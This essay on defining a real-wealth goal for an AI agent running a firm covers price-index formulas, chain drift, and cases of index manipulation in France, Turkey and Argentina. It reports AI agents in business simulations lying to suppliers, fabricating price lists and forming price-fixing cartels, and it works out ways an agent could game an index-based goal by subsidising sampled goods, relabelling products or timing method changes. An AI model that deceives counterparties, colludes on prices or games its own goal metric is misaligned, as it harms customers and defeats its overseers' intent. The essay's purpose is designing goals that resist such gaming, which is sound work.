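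José Azar and Xavier Vives took a more direct approach in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* (2021). Each firm in their model maximises an average of its shareholders' utilities, weighted by their shares. Utility depends on what people consume and not on the unit used to state prices, so the choice of numeraire doesn't affect the firm's objective. But the firm has to know its shareholders' preferences, whereas real wealth maximization requires knowing only what they buy in total. This difference is considerable for a written goal, because a firm can give an agent its purchase records but would struggle to write down its owners' utility functions.

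### How large a firm has to be

Willenbockel thinks the price normalization problem makes little practical difference, because real firms are small compared with the economy. Critics had distrusted certain trade policy models because they thought the results depended on an arbitrary numeraire. He answered that the firms in those models ignore their own effect on incomes and on prices in other industries, so the numeraire never enters their decisions. A fairer complaint would be that such firms are not fully rational, and he set out to measure how much ignoring these effects matters.

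For this he compared two versions of an economy with one monopoly and one competitive industry. In the first, the monopolist behaves as in an introductory textbook and treats wages, other prices and people's incomes as fixed. In the second, it works out its effect on the whole economy and maximises the real income of its shareholders, who live entirely off its profits. The table gives the difference between the two versions for monopolies of various sizes.

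| Monopoly's share of consumer spending (second version) | Difference in price | Difference in output | Difference in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | +0.3% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 3.0% | +1.5% | −3.2% | 0.00% |
| 8.4% | +4.2% | −8.0% | −0.06% |
| 18.1% | +9.1% | −14.6% | −1.45% |
| 50.9% | +29.8% | −31.5% | −10.13% |
| 95.1% | +138.4% | −45.7% | −38.06% |

The textbook monopolist charges more than is good for its own shareholders because it ignores that its price is part of the index used to deflate their income. A monopolist that accounts for 3% of consumer spending overcharges by 1.5%, and one that accounts for 51% overcharges by about 30%. Walmart, which is far from a monopoly, accounts for roughly 3% of American consumer spending. Willenbockel found a similar pattern when he replaced the monopoly with five competing firms.

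These figures support him for today's companies. They are less reassuring about a capable AI agent, because they don't compare one numeraire with another. Willenbockel's table covers a textbook monopolist that doesn't notice its influence on the wider economy, and a fully informed one that uses that influence for its shareholders' real benefit. It leaves out an agent with a dollar goal, which could notice its influence and use it to increase the number of dollars it counts.

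His monopolist can also move prices only by selling more or less of its own product, while an agent might have other ways. Alves Reis was a minor figure in the Portuguese economy when he had 100 million escudos printed for himself, so a small share of consumer spending does not guarantee a small influence on the currency. Limits on an agent's size are still a useful safeguard, but they need to cover more than its sales.

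### What present agents can move

Tests in which AI agents run businesses give some idea of how much current models can influence prices and how they use that influence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the earliest of the vending-machine tests in February 2025, and presented it partly as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical disasters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot its orders.

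Current models do much better. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on Vending-Bench 2 by mid-November 2026, with an average final balance of $16,484.

The agents in Vending-Bench 2 can search the web, email suppliers, stock the machine and collect the takings, but none of this gives them any influence over the dollar. Andon Labs describes no tool for issuing money or altering a price index. Since the agents can't change the price level P, a real goal would rank their options exactly as the nominal goal does.

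The same is true of Make Me a Million-Bench, where each business had $1,000 of real money and a US bank account, according to Faisal. An agent's record in these tests is therefore no evidence of what it would do if it could cause inflation. A simulation could provide that evidence by offering agents a choice like the one between options A and B.

Agents move prices in their own small markets, sometimes by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. Claude told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the new supplier matched it. In another run, Claude multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and passed off the results as its last distributor's price list.

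Agents can also move prices by agreeing on them. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and each one's score is its own balance. Competition reduces those balances. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 running a machine alone and $10,530 in the arena, and Grok 4.7's balance fell from $10,537 to $7,930. A price-fixing agreement could recover some of that money.

Futurism reported an early case in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the arena. A later game pitted GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the account Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple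 of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Newer models have not steadily improved on price fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models. Claude Fable 5 then did worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

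Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Andon Labs saw no collusion from GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7 either, and Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so an agent can evidently do well without a cartel. Four games is a small sample, though, and all three models still deceived their suppliers.

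It is also hard to know how far behaviour in a simulation carries over to real markets. Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that every product has a set price elasticity, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. 新智元 reports that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. An agent that believes its customers are simulated may be more willing to overcharge them, or it may behave better than usual because it suspects someone is watching.

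A real wealth goal would do very little to discourage price-fixing. Suppose every seller of bottled drinks in a country joined a cartel and raised the price from $1.60 to $2.15, and drinks made up 1% of the basket. If each bottle cost the sellers $1.50, their margin would rise from 10 cents to 65 cents, while P would rise by about a third of one percent. Even if sales halved, the cartel would be almost as profitable in real terms as in dollars, so whoever writes the goal has to forbid price-fixing separately.

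## Choosing the basket and the index formula

An agent with a real wealth goal gains whenever the price index P falls, even if the firm can't buy more with its money. Index gaming means raising measured real wealth by lowering the measured price level. The choice of goods in the basket and the formula that combines their prices largely determine how easy this is.

A basket of what the firm buys would measure its purchasing power best. But the more closely a basket fits one firm, the fewer sellers set the prices in it, and the less money an agent needs to move those prices.

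### Four formulas

Each good in the basket has price p₀ and quantity q₀ in the base period, and price p₁ and quantity q₁ now. Its share of total spending is s₀ in the base period and s₁ now. The sign Σ means a sum over all the goods in the basket.

| Index | Formula |
|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ |
| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) |
| Törnqvist | (p₁/p₀)^((s₀+s₁)/2) for each good, all multiplied together |

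The Laspeyres index compares what the old shopping list costs now with what it cost then. It is easy to explain and needs no current quantities, which take time to collect. But people buy less of whatever has become expensive, so the old list tends to overstate the rise in their cost of living, an error called substitution bias. The Paasche index uses today's list and tends to understate the rise. It is useful for separating a change in spending into changes in prices and quantities, because dividing today's spending by the index gives the value of today's quantities at the old prices. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes use the quantities or spending shares of both periods, which removes most of the substitution bias but requires current data.

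Diewert (2023) writes in *Consumer Price Index Theory* that experts don't agree on a single right approach to index numbers, but that the main approaches favour the Fisher, Törnqvist or Walsh index. These three usually give similar results. The IMF's *Updating the weights and linking series* names them, rather than the Laspeyres index, as the target for a consumer price index. Actual indexes often use older methods. Canada, for example, usually takes a geometric mean of prices within each narrow group of products, then combines the groups using a fixed basket, according to Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*.

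The choice of formula matters most when prices and quantities move a lot. Suppose a basket has two goods, each with a price of 1 and a quantity of 1. The price of one good then halves and its quantity rises to 10. The Laspeyres index falls to 0.75, the Paasche to 0.545, the Fisher to 0.640 and the Törnqvist to 0.630. A firm with $10 million therefore has $13.3 million in real terms by the Laspeyres index and $18.3 million by the Paasche.

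### Paying to lower the index

Suppose an item has a weight of 10% in a fixed basket, and the agent pays sellers to cut its price by 40%. The index falls by 4%, so measured real wealth rises by 4.2% (1 / 0.96 ≈ 1.042). But the agent has to pay for the discount on every sale of the item, including sales to other buyers.

Let C be total spending on the basket during the period in which the statisticians collect prices. Buyers spend 10% of C on the item, so a 40% discount costs the agent 0.04C if they buy the same amount as before. The subsidy raises measured real wealth if

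(W − 0.04C) / 0.96 > W

which simplifies to W > C. Other weights and discounts give the same condition, because a bigger effect on the index costs proportionately more. The agent has to be richer than all the spending that the index covers. If buyers respond to the discount by buying k times as much, it needs more than kC.

American households spend roughly $1.7 trillion a month, so a firm with $10 million would lose money by subsidising groceries to lower the CPI, even if its goal depended on a single month's reading.

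The agent can spend much less by subsidising only the varieties that price collectors sample. If those varieties make up a fraction f of the item's sales, the condition becomes W > fkC. If f is 1% and quantities don't change, the agent needs $17 billion instead of $1.7 trillion.

Shoppers can undermine this plan by switching to the discounted varieties. *The Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indexes* (Diewert, 2021) cites a Dutch detergent that sold about a thousand times its usual volume at half price. A thousandfold rise would more than cancel the hundredfold saving from subsidising only 1% of sales. An agent would have to limit purchases, perhaps to one packet per customer.

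A geometric mean gives the agent another way to lower the index. Suppose the statisticians sample ten varieties of an item with equal weight, and the agent gets one of them sold at a thousandth of its usual price. The item's index is multiplied by 0.001^(1/10), or about 0.50. An arithmetic average of the ten price ratios could fall by no more than a tenth. A price statistician would question that price, but a program that collects prices from websites might accept it.

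A custom basket can be so small that the agent already has enough money to manipulate its prices. Suppose the firm deflates its wealth by the rental price of one kind of AI chip at four small providers, which together take in $6 million a month and already have all their chips in use. The agent has $10 million and pays the providers to cut their prices for the month of the final reading.

| Price cut | Cost to the agent | Wealth left | Index P | Measured real wealth |
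|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| 40% | $2.4 million | $7.6 million | 0.6 | $12.7 million |
| 90% | $5.4 million | $4.6 million | 0.1 | $46 million |
| 99% | $5.94 million | $4.06 million | 0.01 | $406 million |

In the last row, the firm beats the $100 million target four times over despite having lost more than half its money. If the providers gave the chips away, P would be zero and measured real wealth would be infinite. A firm that wants chip prices in its index should therefore combine them with many other prices, even though the index will then match its spending less closely.

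### When governments move the index

A government makes large payments that rise with the index, so it can gain from a lower index even if it is not richer than C. France shows how a special basket can make this easier.

In 1950 the French government asked a commission of unions, employers and family associations to draw up a budget of workers' basic needs as the basis for a minimum wage. *Du SMIG au SMIC* (Gautié, 2020) recounts that the members argued fiercely over bars of soap and nightshirts. One employers' representative said a single suit would last a lifetime, since a worker wore it only to weddings and funerals. The commission never agreed, so the government set the wage itself and in 1952 tied it to a price index.

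In 1957 the French government introduced a special index for the minimum wage, which covered 179 items, while the general index covered more than 210. The basket was meant to reflect the purchases of a single, low-paid labourer in the Paris region. The minimum wage rose automatically once the special index had risen by 2%, so the government could delay a wage rise by keeping the index just below that threshold. Under its stabilisation plan of 1963, the government influenced the prices of 90 of the 179 items. The special index rose more slowly than the general index, which replaced it in early 1966.

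Between 1951 and 1967 the average wage rose by 103% in real terms and the minimum wage by only 25%. Replacing the special index with an accurate price index would still have left most of that gap, because a price index compensates workers for inflation but gives them no share in growth. Governments also granted some rises beyond what the index required. But half the items in the special index were open to influence, so nobody relying on it could be sure what it was measuring.

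Before Turkey's May 2023 elections, the government promised households free natural gas for that month and 25 free cubic metres a month for the following year. Reuters' *Turkey inflation dips to 39.6% on relief from free gas* put the expected cost at 40 billion lira, or $1.89 billion. The statistical office recorded the price of household gas as zero when it calculated inflation.

Turkish consumer prices rose by only 0.04% in May 2023. The Central Bank of the Republic of Türkiye's *Summary of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2023) estimates that free gas took 2.4 points off inflation, and records a 21% fall in energy prices that month. The bank analysts Ileri, Tatoglu and Yucel (2023) calculated in *Low inflation realization on zero gas prices* that without the free gas, prices would have risen by about 2.9% that month and annual inflation would have been 43.5% instead of 39.6%.

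The low figure mattered because the government considers six-month inflation when it raises civil servants' pay and pensions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Annual inflation eases to 38 percent in June* gives inflation for the first half of 2023 as 19.77%. Adding back the central bank's 2.4 points would raise it to about 22.6%.

The statistical office had a reasonable case for its method, since households paid nothing for gas and a cost-of-living index ought to reflect that. But a firm with wealth in lira would have recorded a real gain of about 2.4% at the end of May, even though the subsidy did not let it buy any more labour or machinery. An agent that persuades a government to offer such a subsidy gets the gain without paying for it.

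The effect later reversed. In November, households turned on their heating and used more than the free 25 cubic metres. TR Monitor's *2023 inflation could remain below 65 percent* reports that the price of gas in the index rose 479%, although the tariff had not changed. This rise accounted for 1.01 percentage points of that month's 3.28% inflation. If a goal's final reading had been in October, it would have included the benefit of the subsidy but missed much of the rebound.

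A subsidy in the base month has the opposite effect. Czech electricity prices fell sharply in October 2022, when the government introduced an energy savings tariff. A year later, annual inflation was 8.5%, but it would have been 5.8% without the tariff, according to the Czech National Bank's *Inflation accelerates in October 2023 in line with the CNB forecast* (2023). An agent whose goal used October 2022 as its base would have faced a harder target for no good reason.

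Both problems shrink if the goal compares twelve-month averages. An agent that pays for its own subsidies then has to maintain them for a year to get the full effect, which raises C for the United States from $1.7 trillion to roughly $20 trillion. Averaging in the months before May and after October would have diluted the Turkish effect but not removed it, since most households needed little gas beyond the free allowance until the autumn.

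### Sales that leave the index lower for good

A subsidy's effect on prices is temporary, but some indexes stay distorted after a temporary sale ends. A chained index compares each period with the one before and multiplies the results together. If prices rise and fall and end where they started, the index should return to 1. When it doesn't, economists call the error chain drift.

Take the two goods again. In the first period both have a price and quantity of 1. In the second, one halves in price and sells ten times as much. In the third, its price and quantity are back to 1. The chained Laspeyres index is

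(0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 × (1 × 10 + 1 × 1) / (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 1) = 0.75 × 1.833 = 1.375

The chained Laspeyres index ends too high because it gives the discounted good a small weight when its price falls and a large one when its price rises. The chained Paasche index does the reverse and ends too low, at 0.545 × 1.333 = 0.727. A firm that still has $10 million now has $13.75 million in real terms by the Paasche index, even though every price is back to its starting level.

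The two errors cancel in the Fisher index, which ends at exactly 1. They don't cancel if shoppers stock up during the sale and buy less than usual afterwards. Suppose they buy a tenth of the normal quantity in the third period and return to normal in the fourth. Prices are the same in both periods, so the last step leaves every index unchanged and the error remains.

| Chained index | Final level if demand returns to normal at once | Final level if shoppers have stocked up |
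|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Paasche | 0.727 | 0.571 |
| Fisher | 1 | 0.886 |
| Törnqvist | 1 | 0.868 |

These errors are large because the discounted good makes up half of the original spending. Diewert gives an example where it makes up about a tenth. Demand jumps from 10 units to 5,000 during a half-price sale, falls to 1 and then recovers to 10. The chained Fisher index ends at 0.979 and the Törnqvist at 0.972. One sale like that each quarter for ten years would cut the chained Fisher index by more than half, so the firm's unchanged $10 million would count as about $23 million.

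A temporary sale is more attractive to an agent than a subsidy. Shops run sales all the time, so another one looks innocent, and the agent doesn't have to keep prices low until the final reading. It would need to influence the price of a good with substantial weight in the index and find shoppers who stock up. Chain drift can also go upwards if demand adjusts slowly in other ways.

Ordinary shopping produces large chain drift even when nobody is manipulating the index. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, used records of more than 300 million purchases of groceries and household supplies from 2012 to 2019. A Törnqvist index chained every month showed prices falling by 16%, while an index free of chain drift showed them rising by 2.5%. A nominal $10 million is therefore $11.9 million in real terms under the first index and $9.8 million under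 the second. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a Törnqvist formula for its chained CPI, but only to combine broad categories of goods, where stocking up on a single brand matters much less.

Switching between Fisher and Törnqvist doesn't solve the problem either. The Törnqvist drifts more in the examples above, but Ehemman's *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative indexes* finds that it generally drifts less.

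The drift-free alternative in the study by Fox and colleagues is a multilateral index, which compares every month with all the others. Each new month of data changes the results for past months, however, and statistical offices do not want to revise those. They can link results from overlapping periods instead, but that brings back some drift. A firm that needs only one reading, at the end of ten years, could compute a multilateral index once over the whole period. It would have to keep ten years of detailed price and quantity data, so most firms would do better with a published index that doesn't chain individual products from month to month.

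### Counting at old prices

A fixed base avoids chain drift, but its weights go out of date. In the data that Fox and colleagues used, products that the households had bought in the first month made up only 32% of spending in the last month, less than eight years later.

A goal that values things at the prices of a fixed base year has a worse problem, because it overvalues anything that has since become cheap. The United States had this problem with gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of its economy. Until 1996, the Commerce Department calculated real GDP by valuing each year's output at base-year prices. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) calculates 1998 growth using that method with different base years.

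| Prices used | Growth in real GDP, 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Computers explain much of the difference. Their quality-adjusted prices had fallen enormously and their output had soared. The extra computing power that Americans bought in 1998 would have cost a vast sum at 1970 prices, but they bought it only because the price had fallen.

An agent could use the same effect on purpose. Suppose its goal is to own goods worth $100 million at 2026 prices, and the price of computing power falls by 21% a year. After ten years, the same amount of computing power costs about a tenth of what it did. The agent can leave the firm's $10 million in a bank account until the last day, then spend it all on computers. Those computers are worth $100 million at 2026 prices, so the agent has met its goal.

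A Paasche index can hide this loophole. If its basket is whatever the firm currently buys, and the agent has just spent all of W on that basket, then

W / P = Σp₁q₁ / (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁) = Σp₀q₁

which is today's purchases at base-year prices. A Fisher index only softens the effect. If the firm's original basket contained no computers and its cost has not changed, the Laspeyres half of the formula is 1 and the Paasche half is 0.1, so P is 0.32 and the $10 million counts as $32 million. The real wealth maximization of Dierker and Grodal also takes its basket from what the owners buy. That is reasonable while the owners do their own shopping, but an agent that does it for them can choose the deflator along with the goods.

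The Commerce Department solved this by chaining Fisher indexes, so that each year's growth depends only on prices in that year and the year before. In a note accompanying Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, Jack Triplett justifies the Fisher formula with an example economy that produces only apples and oranges. Its output grows by 20% at the first year's prices and by 6% at the second year's. Triplett considers both sets of prices equally valid, so he takes the geometric mean, 13%. Chain drift is a smaller danger here than in monthly shop data, because annual totals smooth out most temporary discounts.

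Chained real figures for the parts of an economy don't add up to the figure for the whole. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP badly understates growth in the rest of the economy. A firm would make a similar mistake if it deflated each subsidiary's wealth by a separate chained index and added the results, and an agent could profit from this by moving assets between subsidiaries. The firm should instead add up all its wealth in current dollars and divide the total by a single P.

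### Better goods, new goods and missing goods

Every formula above assumes that the same goods are on sale in both periods. Over ten years many of them will change or disappear, so statisticians have to decide which goods to compare across the two periods.

When a product improves, statisticians try to separate the value of the improvement from the change in price. One method, hedonic regression, estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as a computer's memory. If a new model costs 10% more but has features worth 20% more by that estimate, its adjusted price has fallen by about 8%. An agent that sells the product can add whichever features the estimate overvalues. It can also keep the price the same while making the product worse in ways the statisticians don't measure, such as slower repairs, so that the recorded price stays flat even though buyers get less for their money.

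New products have no earlier price. Diewert explains that, in theory, statisticians should use the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product in the earlier period. That price is hard to estimate, so statistical offices typically leave a new product out of the index in the period when it appears. When a product is missing, they may carry forward its last price, which biases the index downwards when other prices are rising.

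Together, these practices let the agent hide a price increase. It withdraws a product that sells for $1.00 and relaunches it under another name at $1.20. If the statisticians treat it as a new product, the 20% increase never enters the index. If the product has a weight of 10%, P ends up about 2% too low. A careful statistical office would recognise that it is the same product, but this takes judgement, which a formula in an agent's instructions doesn't include.

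Economists have worried more that the ordinary CPI overstates inflation than that it understates it. In 1995 the US Senate appointed a commission of five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin of Stanford, to study the index. The Boskin Commission reported in December 1996 that the CPI overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It blamed substitution between goods, shoppers' moves to cheaper stores, unmeasured improvements in quality and delays in adding new products to the basket.

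If a CPI overstates inflation by 1.1 points a year, the error compounds to a factor of 1.011^30 = 1.39 over 30 years. If a firm's $10 million kept up exactly with the true cost of living over that period, adjusting it with this CPI would show a fall to $7.2 million in real terms. Over ten years, the same error raises the amount of money needed to meet a real target by about 12%.

Critics of the commission pointed out that more than half of the 1.1 points came from quality changes and new goods, where its estimates relied heavily on judgement. Advocates for retired people argued that the CPI understated inflation for them, because they spend more on medical care and medical prices had risen faster than most. Others replied that medical care had also improved more than the index showed. The dispute is hard to settle, because the ability to buy something that did not exist before has no market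 price.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since changed its methods, so nobody should subtract 1.1 points from today's CPI. Better formulas can remove only part of the bias. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis noted in 1997 that chaining accounts for shoppers switching between broad categories but not within them, for example from romaine to iceberg lettuce. On average, the chained CPI has risen by 0.25 to 0.3 points a year less than the ordinary CPI, a gap of about 3% over ten years. An agent that can influence the choice of index could find respectable economists who support a lower one, so the firm should choose the index before the agent starts.

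### The clause for the $10 million goal

For an American firm with $10 million, the ordinary CPI is a better deflator than a custom index. It matches the firm's spending poorly, but its basket is so broad that the firm could not profit from subsidising the goods in it. The CPI's main formula uses a fixed basket, and Diewert puts the usual substitution bias from annual weights at 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points a year. Over ten years that raises the target by 1.5% to 4%, a small increase that is worth accepting because the agent can't easily exploit the formula.

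The firm could add this to either version of its instruction:

> Real wealth is the firm's total wealth in current US dollars, divided once by P. P is the average of the US Consumer Price Index for all urban consumers over the last twelve months of the term, divided by its average over the twelve months before the term began. The agent may not choose or change the basket, the weights or the formula. If the agent, or anyone it has paid or persuaded, lowers P by subsidising, discounting, altering or withdrawing goods, the firm will correct P to remove the effect.

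## Choosing who measures prices and what happens when the measure changes

The firm's clause depends on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to record prices honestly and publish an index every month. Argentina's statistical agency stopped recording prices honestly in 2007 and did not resume for about nine years. The Bureau published no index for October 2025.

### From shop price to published index

Statisticians turn shop prices into an index in five stages, and somebody with an interest in the result could interfere at any of them.

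| Stage | What the agency does | What an interested party could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Chooses the shops, products and cities | Favour shops with controlled prices, or find out which shops are in the sample |
| Collection | Records prices each month | Write down an official price that customers don't actually pay |
| Imputation | Estimates missing prices from similar goods | Declare an expensive good missing and choose a cheap substitute |
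| Aggregation | Weights the prices and combines them | Drop goods whose prices rise fast, or cut their weight |
| Publication | Rounds the result and releases it | Round down, delay the release or withhold the details |

This kind of interference can cost far less than subsidising the goods in the basket. An agent needs only a cooperative official or a password to get a falsely low price into the record, and the index then falls regardless of what customers pay.

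The early stages are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone with the published weights and component indexes can repeat the aggregation, but once a false price is in a collector's file, it looks like any other. Agencies also keep the names of the sampled shops secret, which stops an agent from subsidising just those shops but also prevents an honest outsider from visiting them to compare prices.

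### Argentina, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) produces the country's price index. According to The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012), the government sent Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of internal trade, to tell INDEC's staff in 2007 that their figures had better not show inflation rising sharply. Moreno forced out Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician responsible for the consumer price index.

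Bevacqua said Moreno had tried to get her to drop the decimals from the monthly figures instead of rounding them. A monthly rate of 1.9% compounds to 25.3% a year. Dropping the decimal would reduce it to 1%, which compounds to 12.7%, without anyone falsifying a price.

INDEC also appears to have recorded prices that shoppers did not pay. Moreno had made agreements with retailers to cap the prices of basic products. Ana María Edwin, who ran INDEC in 2012, complained that the institute had ignored such agreements before 2007, and The Economist inferred that it was now using some of the capped prices. Edwin also defended removing a product from the basket when its price jumped, saying that poor people would "leave those tomatoes for the rich". An index can reasonably allow for shoppers switching to other products, but one that drops whatever has just become expensive will miss much of inflation.

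Edwin in turn claimed that INDEC had overstated inflation in Bevacqua's time, perhaps to benefit people who held inflation-linked bonds. Her evidence, the treatment of the capped prices, is weak because a price index should record what customers pay. But bondholders did stand to gain if inflation was overstated, and the government stood to gain if it was understated.

| | INDEC | PriceStats, a private provider |
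|---|---|---|
| Annual inflation, early 2012 | 9.7% | 24.4% |
| Rise in prices since the start of 2007 | 44% | 137% |

About two fifths of Argentina's public debt was linked to the official index in 2007, so each point of inflation that INDEC left out saved the government money. Suppose an investor held a bond with a principal of 100 pesos at the start of 2007, indexed to preserve its purchasing power. Five years later, the official index would have raised the principal to 144 pesos, but by PriceStats' measure, goods that had cost 100 pesos now cost 237. The principal would have lost 39% of its purchasing power.

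An agent with a real wealth goal in pesos would have benefited from the same error. If its holdings had only kept up with inflation as PriceStats measured it, dividing them by INDEC's index would have shown a real gain of 65%.

### How outsiders found the gap

Provincial statistical offices and private economists had been reporting inflation at two to three times INDEC's rate. Unions, including those representing the government's own workers, used the independent estimates in pay negotiations. Critics could object that each of these sources had a grievance or relied on a small sample.

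In October 2007 the economist Alberto Cavallo began using software to collect prices every day from supermarket websites. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compares the results with official inflation in five Latin American countries up to March 2011, using prices from the largest supermarket in each. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela the online index followed the official one closely. In Argentina it showed inflation at nearly three times the official rate.

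The four other countries make the comparison convincing. If supermarket website prices were generally a misleading measure of inflation, the online index should have been wrong there too. The method leaves out most services and rents, so it could not establish exactly what Argentina's full index should have been. It might have missed an error of a point or two, but the gap in Argentina was much larger.

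Cavallo's work led to PriceStats, and by 2012 State Street, a financial services firm, was publishing PriceStats figures for 19 countries. The Economist noticed that the inflation rates from INDEC and PriceStats rose and fell together. A firm that checked its deflator only for matching rises and falls would have found nothing wrong, so it also has to compare the levels of the two rates.

The government tried to silence people who published other figures. It sent threatening letters to independent economists, and in one it argued that the cost of domestic service did not belong in a price index because it was "a wage, not a price". In 2011 it fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began announcing an average of the private estimates every month. Cavallo was working in the United States, where the government could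 not fine him.

In *Battles over numbers*, Daniel and Lanata Briones (2019) argue that the dispute over the index had become political rather than methodological. They say the loss of trust in official figures and the rise of alternative indexes seriously undermined the government's ability to control inflation.

### INDEC since 2015

A new government took office in December 2015 and declared a national statistical emergency. INDEC stopped publishing its consumer price index for several months while rebuilding it, and referred users to indexes from the province of San Luis and the city of Buenos Aires. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had censured Argentina over its statistics in 2013, lifted the censure in November 2016.

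INDEC has since published inflation figures too high for a government to have invented for its own benefit. Annual inflation was 210% when President Javier Milei took office in late 2023, and Fortune (2026) put it at 33% in July 2026.

In February 2026, Argentina's government postponed a new price index that the statistics agency, INDEC, was about to introduce. The new index would have used weights from a 2017–18 household survey in place of weights from 2004–05. The government said it wanted to finish bringing inflation down first, and the head of INDEC, Marco Lavagna, resigned. The postponement could affect the published inflation rate without anyone falsifying a price, because the two indexes give different weights to services such as electricity and transport. A wealth goal tied only to "the official index" lets whoever controls the agency decide which weights to use and when to change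 them.

### Palladian v Argentina

A change in method can decide whether a very large sum is due. In 2005 and 2010 Argentina issued securities to creditors who had accepted heavy losses on its defaulted debt. The securities paid extra in any year when the economy did well enough. Lord Justice Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, sets out the three conditions for a payment:

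1. Real GDP for the year had to exceed the benchmark for that year in a table.
2. Real GDP had to grow faster than the benchmark did.
3. Total payments could not exceed 48% of the securities' face value.

The table gave the benchmarks in 1993 prices, which INDEC was then using to calculate real GDP. Everyone expected INDEC to move to a later base year before the securities expired in 2035, so the drafters included an adjustment clause. If INDEC used any other base year, each year's benchmark would become

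benchmark in the table × (that year's real GDP in the new prices / that year's real GDP in 1993 prices)

INDEC moved to 2004 prices in March 2014, when it published its figures for 2013. Besides removing inflation, statisticians changed what they counted and how they counted it, and those changes alone raised measured GDP by about 27%. They also changed growth rates. Measured growth for 2008 was 6.76% in the old series and 3.10% in the new one.

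For 2013, the new series showed growth of 2.93%, later revised to 2.3%. Argentina argued that the clause called for one adjustment, which would rescale all the benchmarks by the ratio for 2012 and leave their growth rates unchanged. On that reading, the benchmark for 2013 grew by 3.22%, so no payment was due. The investors argued that the clause called for a new ratio every year.

Under the investors' reading, the change of base year makes no difference to whether the growth condition is met. If b is the benchmark's growth in the table, g is actual growth in 1993 prices and h is actual growth in 2004 prices, the condition is

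1 + h > (1 + b)(1 + h) / (1 + g)

which simplifies to g > b. So the securities pay in the new series only if they would have paid in the old one.

| Reading | Actual growth in 2013 | Benchmark growth | Growth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 prices throughout | 4.9% | 3.2% | Met |
| 2004 prices, new ratio every year (investors) | 2.9% | 1.3% | Met |
| 2004 prices, one ratio (Argentina) | 2.9% | 3.2% | Not met |

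The 4.9% is the increase from INDEC's figure for 2012, 468.3 billion pesos, to the 491.3 billion that the High Court found for 2013. The court had to estimate part of the 2013 figure because INDEC stopped publishing figures in 1993 prices after the third quarter.

### What the courts decided

In April 2023 the High Court in London ruled for the investors, and Argentina became liable for about €1.33 billion across all the holders. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2024. Popplewell thought sensible parties could have chosen Argentina's reading, and that it was even preferable in some respects. The experts agreed that no statistical institution had ever continued an old GDP series in the way the investors' reading required. But the clause required each year's own figures and "constant 1993 prices" for as long as the securities lasted, and the court would not rewrite it.

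The timing of the change also mattered. INDEC had already published three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices. If it had finished the year that way and begun the new series with 2014, Argentina would have owed a payment for 2013 even on its own reading. Popplewell considered this power over timing a real and significant reason for investors to want a clause like theirs. English law would have stopped Argentina from choosing a date at random or for an improper purpose, but Argentina could have picked the cheaper of two reasonable dates.

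An AI agent with authority over its own accounts would have the same freedom. It could use that freedom without lying, as long as it decides when a new method begins.

The investors also alleged that Argentina had acted in bad faith when it produced the figures. Mr Justice Picken (2023), in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, did not decide that allegation because the investors had won without it. The background he describes includes evidence for and against it. In the summer of 2013 the economy ministry had budgeted for a payment that it later decided it did not owe. But the IMF had been demanding the move to 2004 prices since 2011, because it thought the old method overstated GDP, and the March 2014 publication met a deadline the IMF had set.

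### The money and the missing series

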